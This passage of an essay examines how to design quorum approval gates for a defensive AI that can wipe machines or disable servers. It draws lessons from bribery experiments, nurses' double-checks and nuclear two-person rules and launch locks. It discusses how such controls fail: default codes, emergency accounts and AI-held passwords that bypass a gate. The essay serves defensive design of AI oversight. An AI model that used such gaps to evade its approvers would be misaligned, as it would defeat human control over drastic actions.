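The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagined several people who all want the best for everyone, any of whom can take a step that affects the whole group. Each person estimates the step's value, with some error, and takes it if the estimate is positive. One overly optimistic estimate is enough, so the group acts more often than it should even if nobody is unusually careless. If each of five operators would independently make the mistake of disabling a foreign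 server 5% of the time, at least one would do so 23% of the time, and with twenty operators the figure rises to 64%.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a principle of conformity, under which people who could each take an action alone should give weight to the others' judgments as well as their own. It suggests that they can talk first, follow a majority, or ask themselves what it means if everyone else has held back. A quorum gate enforces this by blocking the action until enough people approve, so people don't have to choose to defer.

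The unilateralist's curse is weaker when people make the same mistakes, since twenty operators who read the same faulty report don't have twenty independent chances to err. It also matters little for reversible actions, which is why a defensive AI may quarantine a laptop without approval. Bostrom and his co-authors also describe the reverse problem, in which any one member can prevent something the group should do. An *n*-of-*n* gate has this problem because the most pessimistic approver decides.

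An approval gate inside one organisation doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse when several organisations could take the same action. Suppose a hijacked clinic server is attacking forty companies, and each has a gate that needs 4 of 5 approvers and passes 3.1% of bad requests. If the companies judge independently, the chance that at least one wrongly disables the server is 71%. Sah and Stiglitz describe a whole economy similarly, as a polyarchy made up of hierarchies. Adding approvers inside each company would help only a little. It would be better if all forty needed agreement from one outside body that knows about all their requests, such as the company that hosts the server.

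### One approver from each group

A rule that only counts approvers can't require an outsider's agreement, because any *k* insiders are enough. The alternative is a group-based quorum, which requires at least one approver from each of several groups.

Suppose a company has two approvers in its security team and two in its operations team. Under a 2-of-4 rule, with the same 1% and 10% as before, the chance of a wrongful action is 0.06% and the chance of a blocked one is 0.37%. Requiring one approval from each team changes these to 0.04% and 2%. This looks like a poor trade-off, because it blocks over five times as many actions to cut a small risk by a third.

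But colleagues in one team often share a manager, an office and a login system. If each team also has a 0.1% chance that one event captures all its members, the risk of a wrongful action under the plain rule rises to 0.26%, because two captured colleagues are a quorum. Under the group rule, the attacker still needs somebody from the other team, so the risk is 0.044%, about six times lower. This gain disappears if one event can capture both teams, for example because all four people log in through the same domain, so the groups need to differ in whatever an attacker is most likely to exploit.

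*Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) similarly distinguishes two kinds of backup in military planning. One uses identical units to do the same job, such as parallel communication lines. The other uses different kinds of unit, such as American bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, any one of which could have inflicted massive damage on the Soviet Union. Two approvers from one team resemble the parallel lines, because a single failure could affect both.

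Sah and Stiglitz consider a committee split into two subcommittees that must both approve. They note that the best version can never do worse than the best plain committee, because a plain committee is a special case of it. Yet most real organisations are simple. Sah and Stiglitz suggest, but leave for later research, that one reason may be that simple rules hold up better when circumstances change. A group rule can fail without anyone noticing. For example, if a reorganisation merges operations into security, the list still shows two groups, but one manager may now direct all four approvers.

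The size of the smallest group also affects how easily actions can be blocked. Blocking a plain 2-of-4 rule takes three absent or captured approvers, but if each team of two must give one approval, it takes only two from the same team. If a group has only one member, that person can veto every action, and their absence blocks every action too. Adding a third approver to each team would cut blocked actions from 2% to 0.2%, but would raise the risk of a wrongful action, including the chance that a whole team is captured, from 0.044% to 0.094%.

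## Choosing people who check separately

Calculations for choosing *k* and *n* mostly assume that approvers judge separately. Suppose each of two approvers, working alone, would pass 30% of bad requests. If they judge separately and both must agree, 9% of bad requests get through. If the second approver copies the first one's answer 90% of the time and otherwise judges separately, 28% get through, so the second approver adds little protection.

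### Nurses and the second check

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before the first gives them to a patient. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a paediatric hospital. The observers recorded whether each second check was independent or "primed", meaning that one nurse had shared information that might influence the other, such as a dose they had calculated. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then looked for errors by comparing the observers' notes with the patients' records.

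Hospital policy required a second check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did nearly all of these checks, but only 36 (1%) were independent, and 92.5% were primed. The required checks made no detectable difference to errors: the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The margin was probably this wide because nurses skipped too few checks to allow a good comparison. Westbrook and colleagues concluded that primed checks were no better than one nurse checking alone. They had far too few independent checks to tell whether those would have done better.

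For the other 1,577 doses the second check was optional, and nurses did one 26% of the time. The odds of an error were 29% lower for double-checked doses, and the errors in those doses were potentially less serious. People may check more attentively when a colleague has a real doubt, or the nurses who ask for a check may be careful ones who make fewer errors. The researchers didn't assign the checks at random, so either explanation could be right.

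Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses. In the earlier example of an intruder who does $1,000 of damage a minute, a delay that long would cost about $5,800 per request on average, and a primed check might catch nothing.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses skip or weaken second checks and what makes them comply. The causes included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, having no second nurse nearby, and a belief that the risk was low. Earlier research cited in the review suggests that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work, and that each checker may rely on the other to be careful. It also summarises a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues, which found only three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors, one found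 no link, and one reported only how often nurses complied.

Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems improved compliance in some of the studies, though the evaluations were limited and inconsistent. Compliance is also the wrong thing to measure if the first checker influences the second. At the hospital Westbrook studied, nurses did over 90% of the required checks but did almost none of them independently. An approval log has the same weakness because it records that two people clicked "approve" but not how they reached that answer.

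Nurses rarely check each other's work separately, but Zhao and colleagues used separate checks in their own review. Two reviewers independently decided which studies to include, then compared answers and settled their differences. Their agreement scored 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A company could calculate the same score from its approvers' first answers. A score near 1 across hundreds of requests, some of them doubtful, would be a good reason to check whether the approvers are copying each other.

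### Two officials and one bribe

A second approver who is poor at catching errors might still deter misuse, because a corrupt approver would need an accomplice. Partly for this reason, anti-corruption bodies recommend two-person rules, which they call the four-eyes principle. Schikora (2011) wrote in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* that nobody had produced a theory or evidence to support the principle, and tested it on 192 paid participants at the University of Munich.

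One player could send an official up to 12 units, and the experimenter tripled it. An official who rejected the transfer kept only the amount originally sent, and the rest went to the public. An official who accepted it kept everything and then chose whether to return the favour. Returning the favour gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24. "The public" meant either other participants in the session or a donation to Doctors without Borders. The instructions never mentioned bribery. A selfish official would keep the money and do nothing in return, so a corrupt deal depended on trust, which the same players could build over ten rounds.

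In half the sessions, two officials decided together. Each answered separately first. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and answered again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they didn't agree after that, the honest choice took effect, so either official could veto the deal.

Single officials completed a corrupt deal 25% of the time, while pairs did so 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If the two had decided independently, the veto should have made pairs less corrupt than single officials. With the full bribe, the two officials disagreed at first on 32% of the deals, and the one who could have stopped the deal gave way in 73% of those cases. With the split bribe, they disagreed at first on 39% of the deals, and that official gave way in 53% of those cases. Only about 12% of the statements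 in the officials' messages mentioned the harm to others, while more than half were about how to keep the bribes coming.

In Schikora's data, both officials favoured the deal from the start 24% of the time with the full bribe and 22% with the split one. A lock that counted only these first answers would have let through roughly half as many corrupt deals, though hardly fewer than a single official did. The players might have answered differently had they known there would be no second round. Discussion wasn't the only problem, since about 40% of first answers in pairs favoured the deal, compared with 25% for officials deciding alone. This may be because pairs had learned in earlier rounds how profitable cooperation was, or because sharing the blame made corruption easier.

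*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared groups with individuals in China and Germany. Groups were more corrupt in both countries, whether they were offering or taking bribes, except that German women were less corrupt in groups than alone. All-male groups were the most corrupt in Germany, but in China mixed groups were more corrupt than single-sex ones, so the experiment doesn't give companies a consistent rule for choosing approvers by gender.

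These games are good evidence that once two people can talk to each other, multiplying their separate chances of taking a bribe doesn't reliably give the chance that both will. They are weak evidence of how often a launch officer or a security administrator would take one, because Schikora's players earned only about 14 euros on average and couldn't lose a job or go to prison. A fixed cost of 4 units represented the risk of punishment.

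The game also left out the risk of being reported, which is probably the main deterrent. An official could block a deal but couldn't report their partner, and the briber's money reached both officials automatically. In practice, an attacker who has bribed one approver still has to approach another, who may go to the police.

Screened staff should be harder to bribe than laboratory volunteers, but organisations tend to overrate screening. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes how organisations that see their staff as a carefully screened elite can come to assume that disloyalty happens only elsewhere. One of its cases is the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, who was killed by two of her own bodyguards in 1984.

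### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. His three reasons also apply to approvers.

- Common-mode error is his term for a common cause. A second engine protects an aircraft against engine failure, but it is also one more thing that can catch fire and destroy the aircraft. An extra guard is one more person who might be working for the attackers. A quorum stops one captured approver from forcing an action through, but that approver can still read the requests and warn an intruder of what the AI is about to do. If each approver has a 1% chance of being captured, the chance that at least one is captured is 3% with three approvers and nearly 10% with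 ten.
- Social shirking means that people take less care when they believe others will do the job. An approver who knows that two colleagues will also read the request may skim it.
- Overcompensation means that people who feel safer take more risks. A company might let its AI propose far more drastic actions because "two people have to sign off anyway".

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that Sagan had given a warning but hadn't shown that adding guards was a mistake. Bunn also warned that a site that expands in a hurry may overwork its existing guards, relax its background checks or hold down pay. But more guards also make a two-person rule possible, and one traitor among twenty guards does less damage than one among five.

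Bunn mainly objected that there was no public data on how strong these effects are. To illustrate shirking, Sagan used a guard who, working alone, has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and assumed that each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's chance. Bunn instead tried assuming that each extra guard removes 15% or 5% of everyone's remaining chance. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

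| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Each loses 15% per extra guard | Each loses 5% per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | over 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% |

The same calculations apply to approvers who must all agree, if "stopping an attack" is read as "refusing a bad request". A second person helps under all three assumptions, which disagree mostly about the fourth person onwards. That favours small quorums until a company has measured how its own approvers perform. Bunn thought Sagan's version implausible because many facilities around the world use large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that guards become useless once there are six.

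A working paper called *Redundancy and Reliability* models shirking in teams whose members each choose how much effort to spend, knowing that the others may catch what they miss. Adding members makes the team more reliable only if each 1% cut in a person's chance of missing something raises the effort needed for further care by more than 1%. People working near their limit then save a lot of effort by relaxing slightly, so they relax only slightly. If the effort needed rises more slowly than that, people relax so much that the larger team misses more than the smaller one did. This suggests that adding approvers to a dull task that anyone could do properly with modest effort may be worse than adding them to a hard one.

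Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. Administrators in the model hire guards whenever security seems too low. Each hire strengthens the force but also adds a chance of infiltration, which rises further when there are more guards than the administrators can supervise. Security improves at first but falls before it reaches the target, so the administrators hire even more guards. Shirking wastes money and makes the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation doesn't reduce security by itself, but it makes it easy for a common-mode error to do so. The simulation therefore supports two of Sagan's three mechanisms.

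That support is weaker than it sounds because Ghaffarzadegan built the link between hiring and infiltration into the model and held the capacity to supervise constant, so the results follow largely from the assumptions. They still suggest that a company adding approvers should also spend more on supervising them, for instance by monitoring their accounts for signs of a break-in. Sagan recalled at a Stanford University panel, transcribed in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), that his exchange with Bunn had made them both realise that good empirical work on insider threats was lacking.

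### Two-person access at the National Security Agency

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a strong reason to make a two-person rule work. By May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, had taken about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from its systems. After the first leaks appeared that June, the agency began 40 security measures, including two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of them. The agency had put two into effect properly and two partially, including two-person access, and had fallen short on the other three.

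Staff at the four sites the inspectors visited followed consistent procedures for authorising entry to the rooms, but at three of the sites the inspectors saw unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment inside. The agency also had no guidance on managing keys. Requiring two people to enter gives limited protection if either can open a rack while the other is looking elsewhere. An approval gate has the same gap if the AI holds a password that lets it bypass the gate.

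According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the agency also didn't know before the leaks how many users had privileged access, and the figure it reported afterwards came from a hand-kept spreadsheet that it no longer had. It made some users reapply for access and reported a reduction, but the number of privileged users then rose steadily. It reported some partly finished measures as complete. The NSA replied that it had needed to act urgently after the leaks, that it had greatly reduced the risk by adding several layers of protection, and that nobody could eliminate insider threats.

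Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported that the NSA's inspector general found two-person access badly implemented in data centres and equipment rooms. Defense One (2019) reported the same criticism six years after the leaks. These audits checked whether the rule was in force, so they don't estimate how many thefts it would prevent. They are more useful as a warning that the rule is hard to apply, because an agency with ample money, secure buildings and a recent disaster to motivate it still couldn't do so consistently.

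### Rules for choosing and questioning approvers

The strongest evidence is on why a second person's check can add nothing, and the remedies follow fairly directly from it. No controlled trial has evaluated these remedies, so a company should treat them as sensible defaults and test them.

Approvers should get their evidence from different sources. If the AI proposes to wipe forty machines in the accounts department, one approver can examine the AI's reasons while another pulls login records straight from the machines or calls the department. Two people who read only the AI's summary are in much the same position as the primed nurses. Gathering evidence separately takes longer than reading a summary, but the approvers can work at the same time, so approval takes only as long as the slower check.

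Approvers should answer before they talk to each other. The lock can keep each answer hidden until everyone has replied or run out of time. Bostrom and his co-authors, writing about the unilateralist's curse, suggested that people talk first, which helps when everyone is honest and knows different things. But if an approver may have been bribed, the gate should collect the answers first, so that it has a record of what each person thought before anyone could apply pressure. Approvers can still share facts afterwards, since one may know that a machine on the list controls a hospital's drug pumps. But an approver who wants to change a refusal to an approval should have to give a new fact in writing. Without one, the request should go to a new approver who can't see the earlier votes. Otherwise the gate has the same problem as Schikora's game, in which the official with the veto usually gave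 way.

No approver should report to another, and ideally they shouldn't share the manager who wants the action to go ahead. A junior administrator would find it harder to overrule the head of security than a junior nurse would to challenge a senior colleague, because the administrator's decision is rarer and more visible. However, an approver from another department knows less about the machines and may need longer to decide.

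Changing the pairings makes it harder for two people to build the kind of trust that sustained bribery over ten rounds in Munich. The lock could pick two approvers at random from five for each request. An attacker who controls two of the five could then approve only one request in ten on average, instead of every request under an ordinary 2-of-5 rule. But both people picked must be available. If each approver is absent 10% of the time, the lock blocks 19% of needed actions, compared with 0.05% under the ordinary rule. Drawing new names when someone fails to answer blocks fewer actions but gives the attacker another chance each time. Random pairs therefore suit only actions that can wait.

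Approvers also need time and a way to report trouble. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving independent checks for higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them. A quorum gate therefore needs a second approver on shift who can stop other work when a request arrives. An approver who receives a bribe offer or a threat should be able to report it to somebody outside both approvers' chains of command, because the fear that a colleague will report them is much of what deters attackers from trying bribes or threats.

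The company should then test whether the approvers catch bad requests. Bunn recommended mock attacks to learn how the number of guards affects their performance. He wanted people independent of the guard force to design the attacks, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. Guards in such exercises know they are being tested and carry harmless weapons, but approvers can be tested without knowing it. A separate team can slip a bad request in among the real ones, as Anthropic did with its testers, and record each person's first answer as well as the final decision. The lock must recognise the planted request and do nothing if the approvers let it through.

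## Building the rule into the device: nuclear launch control and permissive action links

Separate checks achieve little if one approver can act alone while the other looks away, as anyone in the NSA's machine rooms could have done with an unlocked rack. American nuclear forces guard against this by building the two-person rule into keys, consoles and, in many cases, the weapons themselves. The rule divides the ability to act, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) explains. One person can still hold the authority to order a launch, and in the United States that person is the president.

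### A Minuteman order, step by step

Two officers in a buried capsule control a group of ten Minuteman missiles. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* describes the procedure for the Minuteman II, a Cold War version. An alarm sounded and a coded message arrived over the loudspeakers. Both officers had to agree that the message was genuine after comparing its code with one from a sealed envelope. The launch keys were in a steel safe with two locks, so neither officer could open it alone. The officers inserted the keys, read the codes aloud to each other and turned the keys at the same moment. The keys were 12 feet apart, so one person couldn't turn both. The sequence took less than five minutes from the first warning, largely because the crew was already on duty beside the equipment.

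*The myth of the big red button*, Wiese's article for the Air Force, describes the same step on today's Minuteman III, where the crew must turn a key and three switches simultaneously, which takes four hands. This ensures that two people are in the room, though not that both are willing. An ordinary approval gate doesn't ensure that two people are present, because an attacker with two stolen passwords can enter both from one laptop. A company can get closer to the missile crews' arrangement by giving each approver a physical security key that they must touch, and keeping the keys in different buildings.

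A completed key turn sends only one launch vote to the missile, and a launch needs votes from two separate crews, so at least four officers have to cooperate. A company could copy this by requiring approval from both members of at least two of five pairs. A plain 4-of-10 rule also needs four people, but 210 different sets of four could approve an action, compared with 10 under the paired rule. If each approver has the same 1% chance of capture as before, pairing makes a wrongful action about twenty times less likely. It also blocks more needed actions, because one absence removes a whole pair's vote. If each approver has a 10% chance of being absent, the paired rule blocks 0.55% of needed actions and the plain rule 0.0009%.

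Putting the pairs in different places also helps protect against common-cause failures, because an intruder who takes over one room gets only one of the two votes needed, however many people are in it.

Missile crews also have a partial veto. One crew can try to inhibit a launch, but according to Wiese several crews together can override it if the launch is authorised. A company could treat refusals the same way, for example by having a 2-of-5 gate require three approvals instead of two once anybody objects. A captured approver who objects would then block about 5% of needed actions, given the same absences, because three of the other four must answer. If a single objection were final, the captured approver could block them all.

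The Air Force can also bypass the crews by setting the missiles to accept radio commands from an airborne command post, in case an attack destroys the capsules or an adversary compromises everyone in them. This makes a blocked launch less likely, but the Air Force then has to protect the second route as strictly as the first. The equivalent in companies is the emergency administrator account that works when the normal login system is down. An attacker who finds that account's password doesn't need to persuade any approvers.

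### Screening the crews

The military screens the people who fill these roles. Wiese writes that the screening program weeds out both those more likely to launch without an order and those less likely to turn their keys when they receive one. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the screening includes a background investigation and security clearance, a medical evaluation, a review of the personnel file, a check of qualifications and an interview. An official then certifies the person as reliable. Periodic evaluations follow, and anyone who no longer meets the standard loses their nuclear duties.

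Most companies couldn't, and probably shouldn't, look into their administrators' medical histories. But they can review the approver list regularly and let someone step down for a few months during a divorce or a debt crisis without treating it as a punishment. People are more likely to report these problems if doing so doesn't end their career.

### Weapons in allied hands

The keys and votes control launches from American silos, but they did not control the use of the bombs and short-range missiles that the United States had placed in Europe, some of them on aircraft that allied pilots flew. The details of one inspection are hazy, but American visitors to airfields in Germany and Turkey reportedly found a fighter-bomber with live nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit, ready to take off. The only evidence of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked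 what he would do if the pilot started to leave without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist with the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

The congressional committee on atomic energy was also concerned that the United States might have legally "lost possession" of weapons on allied aircraft, according to a National Security Archive briefing reprinted by OpEdNews.

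The remedy was the permissive action link, or PAL, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, dates its first version to 1960. In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), President Kennedy ordered PALs for all American weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American units. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had estimated the cost of five options. The narrowest would have covered only the missiles and allied aircraft kept at highest readiness, for about $3 million. Kennedy chose the widest, at about $23 million.

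Wiesner also set out four things such a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

- stop one mentally disturbed person from using a weapon
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- stop American or allied forces from using a weapon without permission during a crisis or in battle
- make a weapon useless to a group or country that seized it by force

He thought existing measures already met the first aim, at least partly, and that the last needed more research. The designer of a quorum gate could benefit from a similar list, because a lock that stops a careless employee may not stop an intruder who has taken over the server running it.

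The computer security researcher Bellovin (2004) argues in *The secret code is 00000000* that PALs were meant to protect weapons that an ally held or an invading army might capture, and had nothing to do with missile launch officers. He is right about the silos, but Wiesner's third aim shows that the White House also worried about American troops in Europe. Bellovin himself mentions the fear that a junior officer whose position was collapsing might use a weapon out of desperation.

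The military disliked the locks at first because they implied distrust and might fail when needed. Bellovin explains that the generals accepted them because locked weapons could be placed closer to the front, where Soviet troops might overrun them. Similarly, a company that can't trust its defensive AI to wipe machines on its own might keep it off the payroll servers, but could install it there if the wipe command required approval from a quorum.

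By the 1990s the United States had also divided authority over weapons assigned to allies. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) requires a valid order to arrive through both the NATO and the American chains of command before American custodians hand a weapon to an allied unit. This is a group-based quorum that requires one approval from each of two organisations.

### Splitting the code and burying the lock

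Some early locks used a "split-knowledge" code, in which each of two custodians knew half the digits. Neither could open the lock alone, in principle, but simple halves have a weakness that is easy to see in a company's software. If two administrators each know half of an eight-digit code, either of them has only 10,000 possibilities left to try, instead of 100 million. (Secret sharing, a cryptographic way to split a key, avoids this because one share reveals nothing about the whole.)

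Limiting wrong guesses makes up for much of the weakness. If the software allows five attempts, an administrator who knows half the code has a one-in-2,000 chance of guessing the rest. Later PALs also limit attempts, and too many wrong codes disable the weapon until specialists repair it.

Such a limit can make blocking easier, because anyone who can reach the keypad can use up the attempts on purpose. This hardly matters for a stolen bomb, since its rightful owner wants it to be useless. But a hospital that needs to shut down its network during an attack can't accept being locked out. Its lock should shut out the account or device that sent the wrong codes and keep accepting valid approvals from everyone else.

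Weapon designers also had to guard against people who tried to get around the keypad. Some early locks were attachments that a skilled person might have bypassed, so later designers put the locks deep inside the weapon. Some weapons also have an active protection system, which the Department of Defense says senses attempts to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys those components. Opening the weapon to get past the lock would therefore ruin it. A separate feature, command disablement, lets a person deliberately disable a weapon, for example before enemy troops arrive.

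The Department of Defense treats protection against accidents as a related but different problem. Lightning, for example, can send electricity to the wrong place without anyone trying to guess a code. Modern warheads therefore contain strong links, switches that stay open until they receive a particular pattern of pulses, and weak links, parts that fail early in a fire or crash and leave the weapon safe. The pattern that signals human intent isn't stored in the weapon, so a person has to enter it.

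Software can copy both ideas. If the program that checks approvals crashes, the wipe command should stay locked, just as a weapon stays safe when its weak link melts. The machine that runs the AI shouldn't store anything that could complete an approval, since an intruder there would find it.

### Where the services resisted

Kennedy's order covered only weapons in NATO commands. According to Common Dreams (2014), the Air Force and Navy for years blocked attempts to put coded switches on weapons that only they held. They argued that a missing code could be disastrous in an emergency, and a senior Air Force general warned that locks would give saboteurs a "fail-disable potential" against the whole Minuteman force. He had a point, because if every missile needs the same code, an enemy could disable them all by destroying or withholding it.

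The Navy had better reasons than the Air Force to go without PALs. Its weapons were mostly at sea, where no ally had custody of them and an enemy was unlikely to capture them, and submerged submarines are hard to send messages to. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) gives the rate for such messages as one bit per minute. At that rate, a twelve-digit code, the length of some recent PAL codes, would take about forty minutes to send, although a submarine near the surface can use faster channels. Instead of PALs, the Navy relied on procedures that required several keys and most of the crew.

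Bellovin reports that by 1997 submarine missiles had a use control system, which blocks the launch rather than the warhead. Submarine crews now also need a code from outside. A defensive AI on a ship or a remote oil platform faces the Navy's old problem that such a code might never arrive, so requiring more people on board to agree may be safer than requiring a code.

### The eight zeros

Bruce Blair was a launch officer in the early 1970s, according to the National Park Service, and later became a nuclear security researcher. In 2004 he wrote that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, had set the code that unlocked Minuteman missiles to 00000000, and that every crew knew it. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), he alleged that the Air Force worried more about delays to a real launch than about an unintended one.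 The military told Congress that crews had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman.

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. In the 1973 edition, the code switches in the capsule were set to eight zeros under normal conditions. Blair points out that the launch checklist had the crew flip one switch to enable the missiles and contained no step for entering a code, which suggests the zeros were not just a resting position until the real code arrived. A code-entry step first appears in a March 1978 manual, after the Strategic Air Command had replaced the panels. The command's official history for 1977, which Blair also quotes, describes a plan to remove the enabling code from the capsules and send it to crews only with a launch order.

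Blair was defending his own claim, but these documents support it much better than they support the denial. The Air Force's statement may be true if it refers to wartime launches, because there were none, but it doesn't explain why the command needed to remove a code from the capsules if crews never had one there.

Contrary to the popular version, the zeros weren't a PAL code and didn't violate Kennedy's 1962 order. As Bellovin notes, a PAL sits inside the weapon, while the Minuteman panel controlled the missile that carried it. The order didn't cover Minuteman, so at most the Air Force went against its spirit. The Department of Defense memorandum *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that officials put off deciding whether to include Minuteman until they had a feasibility report.

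According to Blair, the 1977 change followed from an effort to save money. The Strategic Air Command wanted a smaller crew force, which meant the remaining officers would be on duty more often, so it decided to let one of them nap during a shift. Crews had already been sleeping on duty for years, in violation of the two-person rule. A sleeping officer couldn't act as a check on the other, so the command moved the code out of the capsule. Blair regards this as the first technical obstacle to an unauthorised launch, a danger the written rule hadn't removed.

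Wiesner pointed out in a 1962 memorandum that commanders could keep the code at any level of command, and that giving it to the custodian beside the weapon would restore the readiness and the degree of control that existed before the locks. Printing the code on the crew's own panel goes as far in that direction as possible. A company makes the same choice if it buys an approval product and then pastes the recovery password into the shared notes of the team the product is meant to restrain.

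### Minot and the open blast doors

Elsewhere the equipment worked, but people stopped following the procedures around it. In August 2007 a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Louisiana because staff had mistaken them for unarmed ones. Nobody missed the warheads for about a day and a half. Several people responsible for checking the missiles before the flight had each skipped or shortened a check that would have exposed the mistake. The codes made no difference, because they prevent arming but don't track where a weapon is, and no one tried to arm these.

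In 2013 launch crews deliberately left the blast door of their capsule open while one officer slept, at Minot in April and at Malmstrom in Montana in May, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The rules allowed one officer to nap only with the door closed, so that no outsider could get in while a single officer was awake. The Air Force punished the officers and maintained that the missiles had stayed secure, which is plausible, since the crews no longer had the enabling code. The lapse still removed one layer of protection, and the equipment apparently didn't stop it. A door sensor that alerted another capsule might have prevented it.

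The same year, the Air Force took 17 launch officers off duty for retraining. AP obtained an email, reported in *Air Force sidelines 17 nuke officers* (2013), that described a culture of indifference in which some officers seemed unwilling to challenge or report colleagues who broke rules. That directly undermines the two-person rule, because the second person is there to object. KCRW's *Cheating Scandal Rocks Air Force Nuclear Missile Crews* recounts that 34 officers lost access to launch controls in January 2014, after a drug investigation uncovered widespread cheating on a proficiency test. All of these officers worked under the screening program, so passing it does not guarantee careful conduct later.

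According to the Arms Control Association, several former missile officers blamed the job itself, telling reporters that it had become a career dead end, and the new Air Force secretary looked at reducing the testing burden and offering incentive pay. Approvers for a defensive AI could face a mild form of the same boredom, since most shifts will pass without one of the gravest requests.

Blair obtained a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. The incidents range from mechanical faults to deliberate violations of safety rules, so the total is a poor measure of how close anyone came to disaster. A high count can be a good sign if it means people report small problems. If a company's approval gate has produced no incident reports in four years, the company should check whether staff are reporting problems.

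### Copying the design in software

Bellovin advises computer security engineers to find the one path that every use of a system must take, and to block it there. For a bomb, that point is inside the weapon. For a company's laptops, the equivalent would be a small program on each one that refuses to wipe the disk until it has checked the approvers' digital signatures itself, which takes a fraction of a second. An attacker who gained control of Intune, as the one at Stryker did, would then also have to compromise enough approvers.

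The larger drawback is upkeep. When an approver leaves, thousands of laptops need the new list, and a laptop that has been in a drawer for six months will still use the old list. The program also has to require approval for every way of destroying the data, including reinstalling the operating system and deleting the key that decrypts the disk. An attacker with full control of one laptop might still disable the program there, but would have to repeat the work on each of the others.

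A defender can't install a lock on a third party's server, so the lock on actions against third parties has to sit at the last point the defender controls. That point might be the network gateway that all outgoing traffic passes through, or a separate machine that holds the only credentials for such actions. The AI must have no other route to the internet.

Enabling the missiles is also a separate step from firing them, and Wiese quotes an officer who compares enabling to cocking a pistol. A defensive AI could work in the same two steps. When ransomware appears in the accounts department, the AI quarantines the forty machines there and asks a quorum to enable wiping them for the next two hours. The approvers can take ten minutes to decide. Later, once technicians have confirmed that the backups work, one person on duty gives the command to wipe. Someone who steals that person's account can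 wipe only what the quorum has enabled, and the quorum can't wipe anything by itself. The second step adds perhaps a minute, when the machines are already isolated.

Somebody might leave the wipe function enabled to avoid the nuisance of asking each time. It should therefore lock again automatically when the two hours are up, and extending the time should need a new quorum.

The company then has to look for the kind of neglect that the missile force tolerated for years. Testing whether approvers spot bad requests won't reveal a lock that accepts a default password. Someone from outside the team that runs the gate should regularly:

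- try to wipe a spare laptop with no approvals, with one approval too few, and with approvals that have expired
- look for default codes, shared passwords and approvers' devices that stay logged in
- try the emergency account and any other backup route
- check that machines on the list actually have the lock installed

The last check matters because installation tends to lag behind the order to install. Bellovin notes that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's decision, and that in 1981 half of PALs were still mechanical combination locks. A company can check for a similar gap by inspecting a random sample of its machines. If 5% of its laptops lack the lock, a sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

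When a test shows that people routinely break a rule, punishing them may not be enough. The crews who slept on duty were working 24-hour shifts underground, and the Strategic Air Command made their naps safer by changing the panel. Similarly, if administrators keep sharing a security key because the second keyholder is always in meetings, the company could appoint another keyholder.

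## Splitting a key among the approvers

If a laptop checks the approvers' signatures itself, it needs a current list of approvers, and updating that list on thousands of machines is hard. If the approvers instead share one private key, each laptop stores only the matching public key, which can stay the same for years while the people change. The approvers then need a way to use the private key together without any one of them holding it.

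### Sharing a secret

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method of secret sharing in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point. To share a secret under a 2-of-3 rule, a dealer draws a random line whose height at *x* = 0 is the secret, and gives each approver the line's height at a different nonzero *x*.

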